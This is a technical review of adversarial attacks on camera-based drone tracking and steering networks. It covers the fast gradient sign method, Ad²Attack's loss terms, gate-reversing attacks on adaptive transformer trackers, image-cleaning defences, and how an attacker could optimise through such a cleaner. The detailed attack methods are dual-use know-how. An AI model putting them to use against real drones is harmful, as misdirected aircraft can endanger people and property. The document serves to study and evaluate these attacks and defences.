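# Adversarial attacks on drone tracking and steering, and their effects on flight

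## How a drone steers by camera, and how small image changes mislead it

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Many drones carry a camera, and on some of them a neural network (a program that computes its answers with numerical weights learned from examples) processes each frame and the flight software acts on the result. An attacker can make a network that processes images give a badly wrong answer by altering an image in specific ways, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. On a drone, the wrong answer can cause a wrong movement, but only if several other conditions are met.

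### From camera frame to flight command

These attacks affect two uses of the camera, the first of which is following a target. An operator selects an object, such as a car or a cyclist, and a program called a tracker follows it from frame to frame, reporting its position and size in the image as a rectangle called a bounding box. The flight software then moves the aircraft to bring the box back to the middle of the frame. Müller, Casser and colleagues (2017) built this loop into a simulator in *Sim4CV*. They subtract the centre of the frame from the centre of the box and pass the horizontal and vertical differences to two PID controllers, standard feedback rules that compute a correction from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change.

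*Learning to Fly* (Jamwal and Chebrolu, 2026) describes another design, a conventional controller in which the horizontal offset turns the aircraft (yaw), the vertical offset changes the thrust, and an error in distance tilts the nose (pitch). A drone without a depth sensor can estimate distance from the size of the box, since a nearer target fills more of the frame. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a turn from the box's centre, area and shape, tested only on recorded images.

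The second use is steering along a route with no target to follow. A steering network turns a frame directly into a steering angle and a collision probability. The best-known example is *DroNet* (Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues, 2018), a small network trained on footage from cars and bicycles. It takes one greyscale frame of 200 by 200 pixels. The flight software converts the steering value into a heading and slows the drone as the collision probability rises.

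DroNet computes both numbers from the current frame alone. A tracker also depends on its own previous output, which gives an attacker another way to mislead it.

### How a tracker finds its target

Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) described the design on which many later trackers build in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*. Their tracker, SiamFC, crops a small template image from a box around the target in the first frame. In each later frame, it crops a larger search region around the target's last reported position. The same network converts both crops into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that summarise what each part of the image looks like. The design is called Siamese because the two crops pass through identical branches. The tracker then slides the template's map over the search region's map and computes a similarity score at every position.

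The result is a grid of 17 by 17 scores. If the highest score is in the middle, the target has not moved. Neighbouring cells represent positions eight pixels apart in the search image, so a highest score one cell to the right of the middle means the target has moved eight pixels to the right. SiamFC repeats the comparison at several sizes to catch a target that grows or shrinks. It also lowers scores far from the centre, since a real target rarely moves far between frames.

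Later Siamese trackers produce the box more directly. A classification step scores candidate positions as target or background, and a regression step predicts the box's edges, according to the review *Siamese Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Newer trackers use transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. According to *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026), these trackers cope better when something hides the target or the background is cluttered, but need much more computation.

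The tracker's weak point is its search region. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020) altered this region so that the highest score moved slightly away from the target. The tracker then cut its next search region around the wrong place, and the small errors added up over many frames until it lost the target. This growing gap between the reported box and the real target is called box drift. The penalty on large jumps offers little protection because each step is small, and once the box has drifted, the penalty favours positions near the wrong spot.

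### Measuring a tracker's error

Researchers measure such failures by comparing the reported box with a correct one, usually drawn by hand. The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the tracker reports a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

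Over a whole video, two summary scores are common. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the reported box lies close to the true centre, usually within 20 pixels. The success rate is the share of frames in which the IoU exceeds some threshold. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, *VL-UniTrack* (2026), a paper on tracking from drones and from the ground, averages the success rate over 21 thresholds from 0 to 1, and other benchmarks do much the same. Take four frames with the 100-pixel box:

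| Frame | Error to the right (pixels) | IoU | Centre within 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | 0.82 | yes |
| 3 | 20 | 0.67 | yes |
| 4 | 50 | 0.33 | no |

Precision is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The success rate is also 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5, and its average over the 21 thresholds is 0.69, close to the mean IoU of 0.70.

The two scores can differ for the same box. A target seen from high up may fill only 20 by 20 pixels, and a box 15 pixels off then has an IoU of 0.14 but still counts as a hit for precision. *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking* (2026) therefore adds a version of precision that accounts for the size of the box. This matters for a drone because it uses the centre of the box to turn and may use the size to control its distance from the target.

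The attack by Liang and colleagues cut SiamFC's precision on OTB2015, a standard set of recorded videos, from 0.72 to 0.18 and its average overlap from 0.53 to 0.15.

### How a small change makes a large error

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a network's output wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Write x for the image, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), η for the change, and J for a measure of the network's error. The attacker wants to

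maximise J(x + η), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a quick approximate answer, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(gradient of J with respect to x).

The gradient has one number per pixel, which gives how fast the error rises as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers. The method uses only their signs: the attacker brightens a pixel by ε if its number is positive and darkens it by ε if its number is negative. Stronger attacks repeat this step many times and trim the total change back to the limit after each step.

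A purely linear model shows why this works so well. Let the output be a weighted sum of 40,000 pixels, the number in a DroNet frame, and let the weights average 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Change every pixel by 0.005, a little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and choose each direction to match the sign of the weight. Every pixel now pushes the output the same way, and the shift is

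40,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.2.

That is a tenth of the steering range, which runs from −1 to 1, and it comes from an image change nobody would see. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Their image changes were much larger, a quarter of the brightness range.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel is equally likely to go up or down by 0.005, the changes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and the typical size of their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels. With 40,000 weights of equal size, that is about 0.001, or 1/200 of the effect of the aligned change.

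The best direct comparison between computed perturbations and random noise comes from cars. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that maps a camera image to a steering value between −1 and 1, where raising the value makes the car veer right and lowering it makes the car veer left. They had no correct steering angle to compare with while the car was moving, so they used the network's output in place of J. At strength 1 on their scale, a perturbation computed for each image changed the steering by 0.478 on average over 800 attacks, while random noise that added or subtracted the same amount at every pixel changed it by 0.002. Even their weakest image-specific attack, at strength 0.1, changed the steering about five times as much as noise at strength 8.

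The same figures also show that the network's response is not linear over this range. Between strengths 0.1 and 8, the perturbation grew eightyfold, but the steering change grew only about seventeenfold, from 0.145 to 2.447. In a linear network, the steering change would also have grown eightyfold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more direct test of the idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave linearly near a given image. The idea failed that test because the networks were more nonlinear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The weighted sum still helps explain why many tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why real networks are so easy to fool.

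### What the attacker knows, and where the change enters

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute a gradient, and an attack made with them is called a white-box attack. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term for attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most feed in images and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

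An attacker who doesn't know enough about the target network can train or download a substitute, compute a perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against the target. This is called a transfer attack. It often works, partly because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Only testing can show how well an attack transfers between two particular trackers.

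A digital attack also requires access to the drone's software or video link, because it edits the image data after the camera has captured them. Someone with that access may have simpler ways to do harm. Wu and colleagues assumed the attacker had this access. They also tried a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern applied to every frame, which the attacker can compute beforehand from old recordings. It was weaker, with an average steering change of 0.111 at strength 1, and raising the strength beyond 2 did not increase the effect.

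In a physical attack, the attacker changes what the camera sees or how the camera moves, without altering any data directly. Attackers usually use an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern computed to mislead a neural network. The patch has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting and despite the camera's limitations, as NIST notes of physical attacks on object detectors. However, using a patch requires no access to the drone's systems.

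### From recorded images to flight

Most published results come from open-loop tests, in which researchers run the network on recorded images, so its output doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the aircraft responds to the network's output, and its movement changes the next image.

Even without an attacker, a tracker that does well on recorded frames can fail when it steers a drone. Müller and colleagues tested five trackers both on recorded frames and in control of a simulated drone following a moving car. C-COT, which had won a major tracking contest in 2016, came close to the best of them on recorded frames. When it steered the drone, it lost the car soon after the start at every speed, because it processed less than one frame per second and the drone moved jerkily in response to outdated information. A much simpler tracker that processed over 200 frames per second did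 best. Borne and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem on a computer of the kind drones carry. A test that simulated processing delays came on average 6.4 times closer to the onboard success rate than an established test did.

Feedback can limit an attack's effect or make it worse. Suppose an attack holds the reported box a constant 30 pixels to the right of the target. The drone turns until the box is centred, then stops with the real target 30 pixels left of centre, which is only a minor error. If the box keeps drifting, the drone keeps turning and may lose sight of the target, after which the tracker cannot recover it. A steering network is more vulnerable to a constant attack because it has no target to correct its course against. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the car left the road within seconds.

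An attack therefore changes a drone's flight only if the changed image causes a wrong output, the wrong output causes a wrong command, and the wrong command alters the flight. Any of these steps can fail. Smoothing may absorb a brief error before it becomes a command. The conventional controllers that Jamwal and Chebrolu describe cap every command at a fixed limit, and when the target counts as lost, they ignore the camera and only steady the aircraft. Some drones also run an anomaly detector, software that raises an alarm when sensor readings do not fit the expected motion. A fall in precision from 0.72 to 0.18 on recorded video shows that changed images caused wrong outputs, but it does not test whether those outputs would lead to wrong commands or alter the flight.

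## Ad²Attack: making a drone's tracking box drift

Fu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Ad2Attack*, presented an early attack aimed specifically at drone trackers. The name, also written Ad²Attack, is short for adaptive adversarial attack. The attack is digital. A small network alters the search region in each frame, which makes the tracker's reported box drift off the target. Members of the team had built three of the seven trackers they attacked. Their results come from recorded video, except for a test on an onboard computer, which did not measure flight.

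### Earlier attacks and the problem of speed

By then researchers had already attacked general-purpose trackers. *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) altered only the template from the first frame. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2020) altered every frame, starting each time from the change computed for the frame before. It could also lead the box along a chosen path. On UAV123, a collection of drone videos, one tracker's box stayed within 20 pixels of that path in 54.8% of frames. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network in advance to lower ("cool") the scores around the target and shrink the box. *IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) did not need the tracker's weights. It tried random changes and kept those that moved the reported box most. This cut the precision of SiamRPN++,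 a widely used Siamese tracker, from 0.905 to 0.644 on the OTB100 videos.

A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and an attack that takes longer either misses the frame or delays the tracker. SPARK needed 62 milliseconds per frame on average. Guo and colleagues also tried a more basic attack that repeated the gradient step ten times on every frame, which needed 326 milliseconds. The cooling-shrinking attack took less than 9 milliseconds, but it ran on a desktop graphics card.

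A drone's onboard computer is far less powerful than a data-centre chip. In their review of Siamese trackers, Fu and colleagues put the Jetson AGX Xavier, a common onboard computer, at up to 32 trillion operations per second and the A100, a data-centre chip, at 2,496 trillion. *SiamAPN++* (2021) reports that its tracker, which was built for drones, runs at about 35 frames per second on that Jetson. The IoU attack runs the tracker about 21 times per frame, which would take 0.6 seconds at that speed if the attacker had to do it on the drone. The one-shot attack doesn't have to keep up with the video because it finishes before tracking begins, but the attacker has to be in place when the operator selects the target.

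### Shrinking the search image and rebuilding it

Ad²Attack saves time by shrinking the image first. After the tracker cuts out its search region as usual, the attack halves the width and height of this image one or more times, and a network then enlarges it step by step to its original size. Each halving leaves a quarter of the pixels, so the layers that work on the small image need much less computation.

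Ad²Attack enlarges images in much the same way as programs that sharpen photographs. At every step, ordinary interpolation doubles the image's width and height, which leaves it smooth, and a network adds a correction. Ad²Attack's network has learned corrections that look like the lost detail a sharpening program would restore, but that mislead the tracker. One block in the network gives extra weight to the places that matter most for finding the target.

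The attack is called "adaptive" because the number of halvings depends on how much of the previous frame the search region covered. A region covering 2% of the frame is halved twice, and one covering 0.5% is halved once. Small targets are shrunk less because they have little detail to lose, and heavy shrinking would leave visible blur.

Fu and colleagues trained the network on search regions from GOT-10k, a large collection of general videos, with SiamRPN++ as the tracker to mislead. After training, the attack needs no gradients and only one pass through the network for each frame. But the attacker needs access to the drone's software between the step that cuts out the search region and the tracker's network that processes it. Guo and colleagues tested a version of SPARK that worked without the tracker's last reported box. It lowered the tracker's precision by 67.7 percentage points, compared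 with 78.9 for the full version. Fu and colleagues did not test a version of Ad²Attack that needs less access.

### The three loss terms

Training adjusts the rebuilding network to reduce the loss, a single number computed from the tracker's outputs and the altered image. The loss is the sum of three terms.

The score-reversal loss acts on the tracker's classification step, which gives each position in the search region a probability p of being the target. Write p′ for the probability after the attack. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

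sum over target positions of (p′ − p) + sum over background positions of (p − p′).

The loss falls when the target looks less like itself to the tracker and the background looks more like the target. Suppose the attack lowers the score of a position on the target from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the score of one in the background from 0.1 to 0.6. The loss is then −1.0, and a tracker that picks the highest score puts its box on the background.

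The box-drift loss acts on the regression step, which predicts four corrections to the box. Two of them, x and y, move its centre, and the other two, w and h, change its width and height. Without its weights, the loss is

max(w + h, a) − min(x² + y², b).

Training pushes w + h down, which shrinks the box, and pushes x² + y² up, which moves the centre away. The constants a and b limit both effects in a single frame, because errors beyond those limits don't improve the training objective any further. Yan and colleagues had built similar limits into their attack because, without them, training keeps optimising for a larger effect and the changes to the image become hard to control.

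Because x² + y² is a squared distance, shifts of the same size count equally in every direction. The attacker can therefore move the box off the target but, unlike an attacker using SPARK, can't choose where it goes. The 2020 attack on SiamFC by Liang and colleagues also used a "drift loss", but it worked on the score map. Ad²Attack's loss works on the box's coordinates, so it can distort the box's size as well.

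The third term penalises the overall pixel difference between the altered search region and the original, to keep the attack unnoticeable. Unlike the limit ε in the fast gradient sign method, it doesn't cap the change to any one pixel. Fu and colleagues print example images but don't measure how visible the changes are. Liang and colleagues did measure this for their attack, and their altered OTB2015 videos averaged 0.93 on a standard index of image similarity, where 1 means identical.

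### How small errors add up

The search region follows the last reported box and, as Yan and colleagues point out, scales with its size. A shrinking box therefore narrows the area the tracker searches, while the drift moves that area away from the target.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two effects combine. A target 40 pixels wide stays still in the image, and the search region initially reaches 80 pixels to either side of the box's centre. In every frame, the attack moves the box 5 pixels to the right and shrinks it by 3%. After 8 frames, the box no longer touches the target, but the target is still inside the search region, so the tracker could find it again if the attack stopped. After 15 frames, or half a second of video, the whole target lies outside the region and the tracker can't recover it. Without the shrinking, this would take 20 frames.

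### Results on seven trackers

Fu and colleagues ran seven Siamese trackers on three collections of recorded drone video, UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112, with and without the attack. These are the averages over the three collections:

| Tracker | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | Loss | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.796 | 0.306 | 62% | 0.605 | 0.123 | 80% |
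| SiamGAT | 0.795 | 0.338 | 57% | 0.611 | 0.185 | 70% |
| SiamAPN | 0.763 | 0.409 | 46% | 0.569 | 0.173 | 70% |
| HiFT | 0.723 | 0.391 | 46% | 0.543 | 0.263 | 52% |
| SiamAPN++ | 0.765 | 0.472 | 38% | 0.572 | 0.219 | 62% |
| SiamMask | 0.793 | 0.495 | 38% | 0.596 | 0.334 | 44% |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.784 | 0.527 | 33% | 0.583 | 0.354 | 39% |

All seven trackers lost a larger share of their success score than of their precision. A shrinking box would produce this pattern. A box centred on the target but with half its width and height has an IoU of only 0.25, yet still counts as a hit for precision. Under attack, SiamAPN kept the centre of its box within 20 pixels of the target's in 41% of frames, while its success score, roughly the mean IoU over all frames, was 0.173. Even if the other frames contributed nothing, the IoU in the well-centred frames averaged no more than about 0.42. Small targets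 probably account for some of the gap too, because 20 pixels is a generous margin for them. If the box shrank, a drone that judged distance by its size would overestimate its distance from the target and fly closer, even while pointing in the right direction.

Fu and colleagues swap the usual definitions of precision and success, writing that precision measures the overlap of the boxes and success the distance between their centres. Chen and colleagues give the usual definitions. The precision scores that Fu and colleagues list, 72% to 80%, fit the usual definition, since Guo and colleagues measured a clean precision of 76.9% by centre distance for a version of SiamRPN++ on UAV123. So the mistake is probably only in the wording, but it carries over into Fu and colleagues' comments on the method, where they link an enlarged box to lower precision and a shifted centre to lower success.

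The seven trackers are no longer current designs, and Ad²Attack is less effective against AVTrack, a newer drone tracker. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained the attack against AVTrack, but it lowered the tracker's precision on UAV123 only from 84.8% to 78.5%. Random noise lowered it to 82.7%.

Some earlier attacks have done no better. Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, tested them on MixFormerM, a transformer tracker. The cooling-shrinking attack left the accuracy of its boxes practically unchanged, and the IoU attack lowered its combined accuracy and robustness score by 19%. In its original form, SPARK can't run on MixFormerM, because it relies on a list of candidate boxes that MixFormerM doesn't produce. On TransT-SEG, a transformer tracker that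 does produce this list, SPARK cut the same score by 96%. Newer trackers may therefore seem robust partly because they don't produce the outputs that older attacks rely on.

### Why the training tracker lost least

The attack had the least effect on SiamRPN++ (last row of the table). This is odd because Fu and colleagues trained the attack on that tracker, which should have made it the most affected.

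The cooling-shrinking attack, also trained on SiamRPN++, was, as usual, less effective against other trackers. On the LaSOT videos, it reduced SiamRPN++'s success score by 64% and those of three other trackers by only 12% to 14%. SPARK transferred even less well. A perturbation computed on a version of SiamRPN++ with a deep feature extractor, ResNet-50, lowered that version's precision by 29.8 points, but lowered the precision of a version with a shallower one, AlexNet, by only 2.0 points.

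Fu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but they explain the top row by noting that SiamCAR finds the target's centre from its score maps, which the score-reversal loss attacks directly.

Perhaps SiamRPN++ is just harder to fool. Guo and colleagues found that deeper networks were harder to attack, and SiamRPN++ lost 78.9 points to SPARK when it used AlexNet, a shallow network. But Fu and colleagues do not state which version of SiamRPN++ they used. Chen and colleagues also judged SiamRPN++ more robust than its predecessor, SiamRPN, though their figures barely support this, since SiamRPN++ lost 57.7 points of precision and SiamRPN lost 59.8. They have better evidence that SiamMask is robust. It lost only 18.7 points, which they attribute to its extra training in outlining the target pixel by pixel. SiamMask also comes second from the bottom in the table above.

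Another possible reason is redundancy. SiamRPN++ and SiamMask start from many preset candidate boxes, called anchors, and correct each one towards the target. Chen and colleagues note that many anchors can end up on the target in such a tracker, so an attack that suppresses only the best candidate achieves little. *Siamese Anchor Proposal Network for High-Speed Aerial Tracking* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes SiamAPN, which uses far fewer candidates and fits them to each image. SiamAPN lost more than SiamRPN++ and SiamMask, and SiamCAR and SiamGAT, which use no anchors, lost the most. This order fits the redundancy explanation, but seven trackers that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues even suggest the opposite for SiamFC, that its lack of alternative anchors may have protected it.

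The table may also not measure transfer, which would leave nothing to explain. The code page of Li, a co-author of Ad²Attack, offers the attack for SiamAPN and lists versions for SiamCAR, SiamGAT, HiFT and SiamAPN++ as still to come. If those versions contain separately trained attack networks, the table compares attacks tailored to each tracker. But they could equally be code that connects a single attack network to each tracker. The paper mentions training only on SiamRPN++.

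### Which part of the attack does the damage

Shrinking and enlarging an image blurs it, and the blur alone might confuse a tracker. Fu and colleagues checked this with SiamAPN on the UAVDT videos by adding the parts of the attack one at a time:

| Search image | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.710 | 0.516 |
| Shrunk, then enlarged by plain interpolation | 0.694 | 0.503 |
| Attack without the block that emphasises the target | 0.664 | 0.406 |
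| Full attack | 0.422 | 0.170 |

Blur accounts for only 0.016 of the total precision loss of 0.288. Most of the loss, 0.242, appears only when the network includes the block that concentrates on the target. Without that block, the attack still lowers the success score noticeably, but it moves the centre of the box too little to affect precision much.

Fu and colleagues didn't remove the loss terms one by one, so we can't tell whether the reversed scores or the box-drift loss did more harm. Yan and colleagues ran that check on their own attack and found that the box-shrinking term made it clearly stronger when they altered the search region. Fu and colleagues also didn't run their attack at full resolution, which would have shown how much time shrinking the image saves.

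### The test on an onboard computer

In what they call a real-world test, Fu and colleagues ran SiamAPN and the attack on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the kind of computer a drone carries. They show three sequences, each with the attacked box, the true box and a curve of their IoU over time. The tracker soon lost its target completely, so the attack's effect isn't limited to the standard video datasets.

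*Ad²Attack* gives the attack's speed as 72 frames per second, "without a great reduction of the tracking speed", but doesn't report how fast the tracker ran with and without the attack. The figure probably covers the attack alone, since *SiamAPN++* gives only about 35 frames per second for its tracker, the successor to SiamAPN, on the same computer. The attack would then take 14 milliseconds per frame, and a tracker like SiamAPN++ takes 29. If they run one after the other, they process about 24 frames per second, a third fewer than the tracker alone. Liang and colleagues measured a similar slowdown with AVTrack, from 79.5 to 49.7 frames per second. A frame-by-frame IoU curve would not show the delay, but the delay might change how a drone flies, as it did with the slow C-COT tracker in Müller and colleagues' simulator.

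Fu and colleagues report no positions, headings or flight commands, so their results don't measure what the aircraft did. They also don't state whether the tracker was steering a drone during the test. If a pilot was flying, or the computer was processing stored video, the test was open-loop like the others, but on different hardware. They did not test whether an onboard anomaly detector would detect the attack.

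The IoU curves don't show how the drone would fly. IoU drops to zero as soon as the two boxes separate, and it stays there whether the reported box is 50 pixels from the target or 500, although the larger error would make the drone turn much further. In the made-up example, the box was 75 pixels from the target when the tracker lost the target for good. The drone's next move would depend on whether the box settled on a patch of background or kept sliding, and on whether the flight software recognised that the target was lost. The drone might keep turning, stop with the target still in view, or disregard the camera input and hold steady, and the IoU curve could be the same in all three cases.

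## Attacking and defending newer drone trackers

The seven trackers that Fu and colleagues attacked run the same computation on every frame. Many newer drone trackers are transformers, which need more computing power. Some of these, called adaptive trackers, save computation by skipping parts of the network on frames that seem not to need them. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), Liang and colleagues present an attack that reverses the choice of which parts to skip. Other researchers have built add-on networks that clean each image before the tracker processes it.

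### How an adaptive tracker skips computation

A transformer tracker passes the image through a stack of blocks, each refining the features from the one before. In AVTrack, a small scoring network called a gate precedes many of the blocks. The tracker runs the block if the gate's score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the features on unchanged. SGLATrack has a selection module that keeps only one of its deep blocks, and LGTrack makes such choices in only three blocks.

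A gate either runs a block or skips it. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.501 runs the block and a score of 0.499 skips it, so a tiny change in the score can add or remove the block's entire contribution to the features. Liang and colleagues express this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If two inputs on either side of the threshold are 2ε apart and their outputs differ by D, the ratio is D/(2ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

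This proves that the output jumps at the threshold, but not that ordinary video frames lie near a threshold or that skipping one block does much harm. In measurements on AVTrack, averaged over four sets of videos, the attack reversed 5% of the decisions in blocks 2 to 4, 63% in blocks 5 to 7 and 90% in blocks 8 to 11. The disturbance grew from block to block until it was large enough to push the later scores across their thresholds, so the jump at the threshold probably matters less than the growth before it.

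### Two things to disturb

An ordinary attack on a tracker maximises the error of the reported box. The new attack adds an objective that doesn't involve the box. Count a gate's score as positive if the tracker runs the block and negative if it skips it. The attack network learns to

minimise the average, over all gates and frames, of (sign of the clean score) × (score under attack).

Suppose two gates have clean scores of +2 and −1. Without an attack, the products are 2 and 1, and their average is 1.5. If the attack changes the scores to −1 and +3, the products are −1 and −3, and their average is −2. The tracker then skips the first gate's block, which it needed, and runs the second gate's block unnecessarily.

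Liang and colleagues combine this with three more familiar terms. One flattens the tracker's score map, one makes the features differ from those of the original image, and one keeps the change hard to see. As in Ad²Attack, a network trained in advance alters each search region in a single pass. The attack is white-box and digital.

### Accuracy and speed under attack

No pixel changed by more than 0.025 of the brightness range, or about 6 of the 255 steps. The tests used recorded drone videos from DTB70, UAV123, UAVDT, VisDrone2018 and UAVTrack112, plus a version of UAV123 at 10 frames per second. These are the averages over the six sets, with a separate attack network for each tracker:

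| Tracker | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | Success, clean | Success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTrack | 0.835 | 0.159 | 0.645 | 0.086 |
| SGLATrack | 0.830 | 0.180 | 0.645 | 0.143 |
| LGTrack | 0.831 | 0.440 | 0.641 | 0.347 |

LGTrack lost least, which fits the idea that the gates are the weak point, since it has the fewest choices to reverse.

But an attack that ignores the gates can reduce precision almost as much. RTAA, an older method that computes a new change for every frame, lowered AVTrack's precision on DTB70 from 0.843 to 0.190, while the new attack lowered it to 0.161. RTAA was allowed slightly larger pixel changes, and it trailed the new attack by more on the other datasets. The two attacks differ more clearly in speed. AVTrack ran at 79.5 frames per second without an attack, 62.5 with the new attack and 4.6 with RTAA.

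The drop from 79.5 to 62.5 frames per second means that each frame takes 3.4 milliseconds longer. Liang and colleagues don't separate the attack network's running time from any change in AVTrack's, which could rise or fall because the attack switches some blocks off and others on. They also adapted SlowFormer, an attack designed to make image classifiers do more computation, but they report only its effect on accuracy. SlowFormer lowered AVTrack's precision on UAV123 to 0.827, the same as random noise did.

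A change computed for one of the three trackers did much less harm to the other two. Liang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the gates' thresholds. An attacker would therefore need to know which tracker the drone runs.

### How much of the damage comes from the gates

To separate the altered image from the altered route through the network, Liang and colleagues swapped them. They ran altered images while forcing AVTrack to make its original choices, and clean images while forcing it to make the choices it had made under attack. The average success scores were:

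| Image | Route | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 0.645 |
| Altered | Original | 0.542 |
| Clean | Reversed by the attack | 0.417 |
| Altered | Reversed by the attack | 0.086 |

They conclude that the reversed route causes the overwhelming majority of the damage, because restoring the original route recovers about 82% of the loss. The table supports a weaker claim. The altered image alone causes a loss of 0.103 and the reversed route alone causes a loss of 0.228, but together they cause a loss of 0.559. About two-fifths of that loss appears only when both are present.

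The swap also doesn't show that a tracker without gates would be safe. Liang and colleagues trained the attack to reverse gates, so it naturally does less when the gates can't change. An attacker facing a fixed network would train the attack to do something else.

Their other evidence is mixed. When they removed the gate objective, AVTrack's precision on DTB70 under attack rose from 0.161 to 0.527, the largest effect of any component in that test. But when they only reduced the objective's weight, precision rose to 0.848, slightly above AVTrack's precision without an attack. Reducing the weight of a useful objective shouldn't hurt the attack more than removing it, and they don't explain the difference.

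Under attack, the IoU on DTB70 first fell below 0.5 after 25 frames on average, compared with 176 without the attack. At 30 frames per second, 25 frames is less than a second of video. However, a box with an IoU just under 0.5 may still cover much of the target. The study includes IoU curves labelled as coming from a "UAV tracking platform" but no positions, headings or flight commands, so it doesn't show any effect on flight.

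### Cleaning the image before the tracker processes it

In *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, Jia, Li and colleagues put a network in front of an unchanged tracker. The network is trained to reproduce the original image from an attacked one, by shrinking each search region in steps and then rebuilding it at full size. Ad²Attack also rebuilds a shrunken image, but does so to mislead the tracker.

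During training, Jia and colleagues compared the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel, by the features the tracker computes inside its network, and by the tracker's final scores and box corrections. They compared the features to counter attacks such as TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations), which distorts the features instead of targeting the final output.

They trained the cleaner with SiamRPN++ on images altered by Ad²Attack, the cooling-shrinking attack and TAP, and tested it on those three and on SPARK. For comparison, they ran a rival cleaner by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, which rebuilds each image from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, guided by a text label for the target. SiamRPN++ has an average precision of 0.809 on UAVTrack112, UAV123 and UAVDT when there is no attack. Under attack, the averages were:

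| Attack | No cleaning | Cleaner of Jia and colleagues | LRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad²Attack | 0.538 | 0.770 | 0.674 |
| Cooling-shrinking | 0.432 | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| SPARK | 0.430 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| TAP | 0.508 | 0.750 | 0.545 |

Across the four attacks, the cleaner restored precision to 95.8% of its normal value and success to 93.2%. Without retraining, the same cleaner did nearly as well with SiamAPN and SiamMask. The weakest result was with SiamAPN under TAP, where success returned to only 76.5% of normal.

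The comparison with LRR is less favourable than it looks. The new cleaner's large advantage is on TAP, an attack that Jia and colleagues had trained it on, while Chen and colleagues had trained LRR only on the fast gradient sign method. LRR did better on SPARK, the only attack in the table that neither cleaner had been trained on. A fairer test of the feature comparison is against Jia and colleagues' earlier cleaner, which lacked it and was retrained on the same images. Under TAP, the earlier cleaner reached 0.677, against 0.750 for the new one.

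On clean video, the cleaner lowers SiamRPN++'s precision slightly, from 0.809 to 0.789, but it reduces speed much more. On a drone platform with a Jetson AGX Xavier, SiamRPN++ fell from 40 to 12 frames per second, or from 25 to 83 milliseconds per frame. With a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, the tracker would process only two frames in five on every flight, even without an attack. Similar delays made the C-COT tracker lose the car it was following in Müller and colleagues' simulator, so a cleaner that restores the tracker's box on recorded video could still make a drone follow its target worse.

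In their real-world test, Jia and colleagues tracked a runner and a scooter rider. Ad²Attack drove the IoU to zero, and the cleaner brought it back to about its normal level. They report bounding boxes and IoU curves but not how the aircraft moved.

Running the cleaner only when needed would take less computation. *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, by Jia, Li and Yuan, describes the earlier version of this defence, which also had an anomaly detection module. A reliable detector that needs little computation might let a drone skip the cleaning on normal frames, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

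### When the attacker knows about the cleaner

All four attacks in the table above target the tracker alone. An attacker who knows about the cleaner can treat the cleaner and the tracker as one long network. Instead of maximising the error of tracker(x + η), the attacker maximises the error of

tracker(cleaner(x + η)),

and so looks for changes that survive the cleaning. This is an adaptive attack (the word describes the attacker here, and has nothing to do with adaptive trackers).

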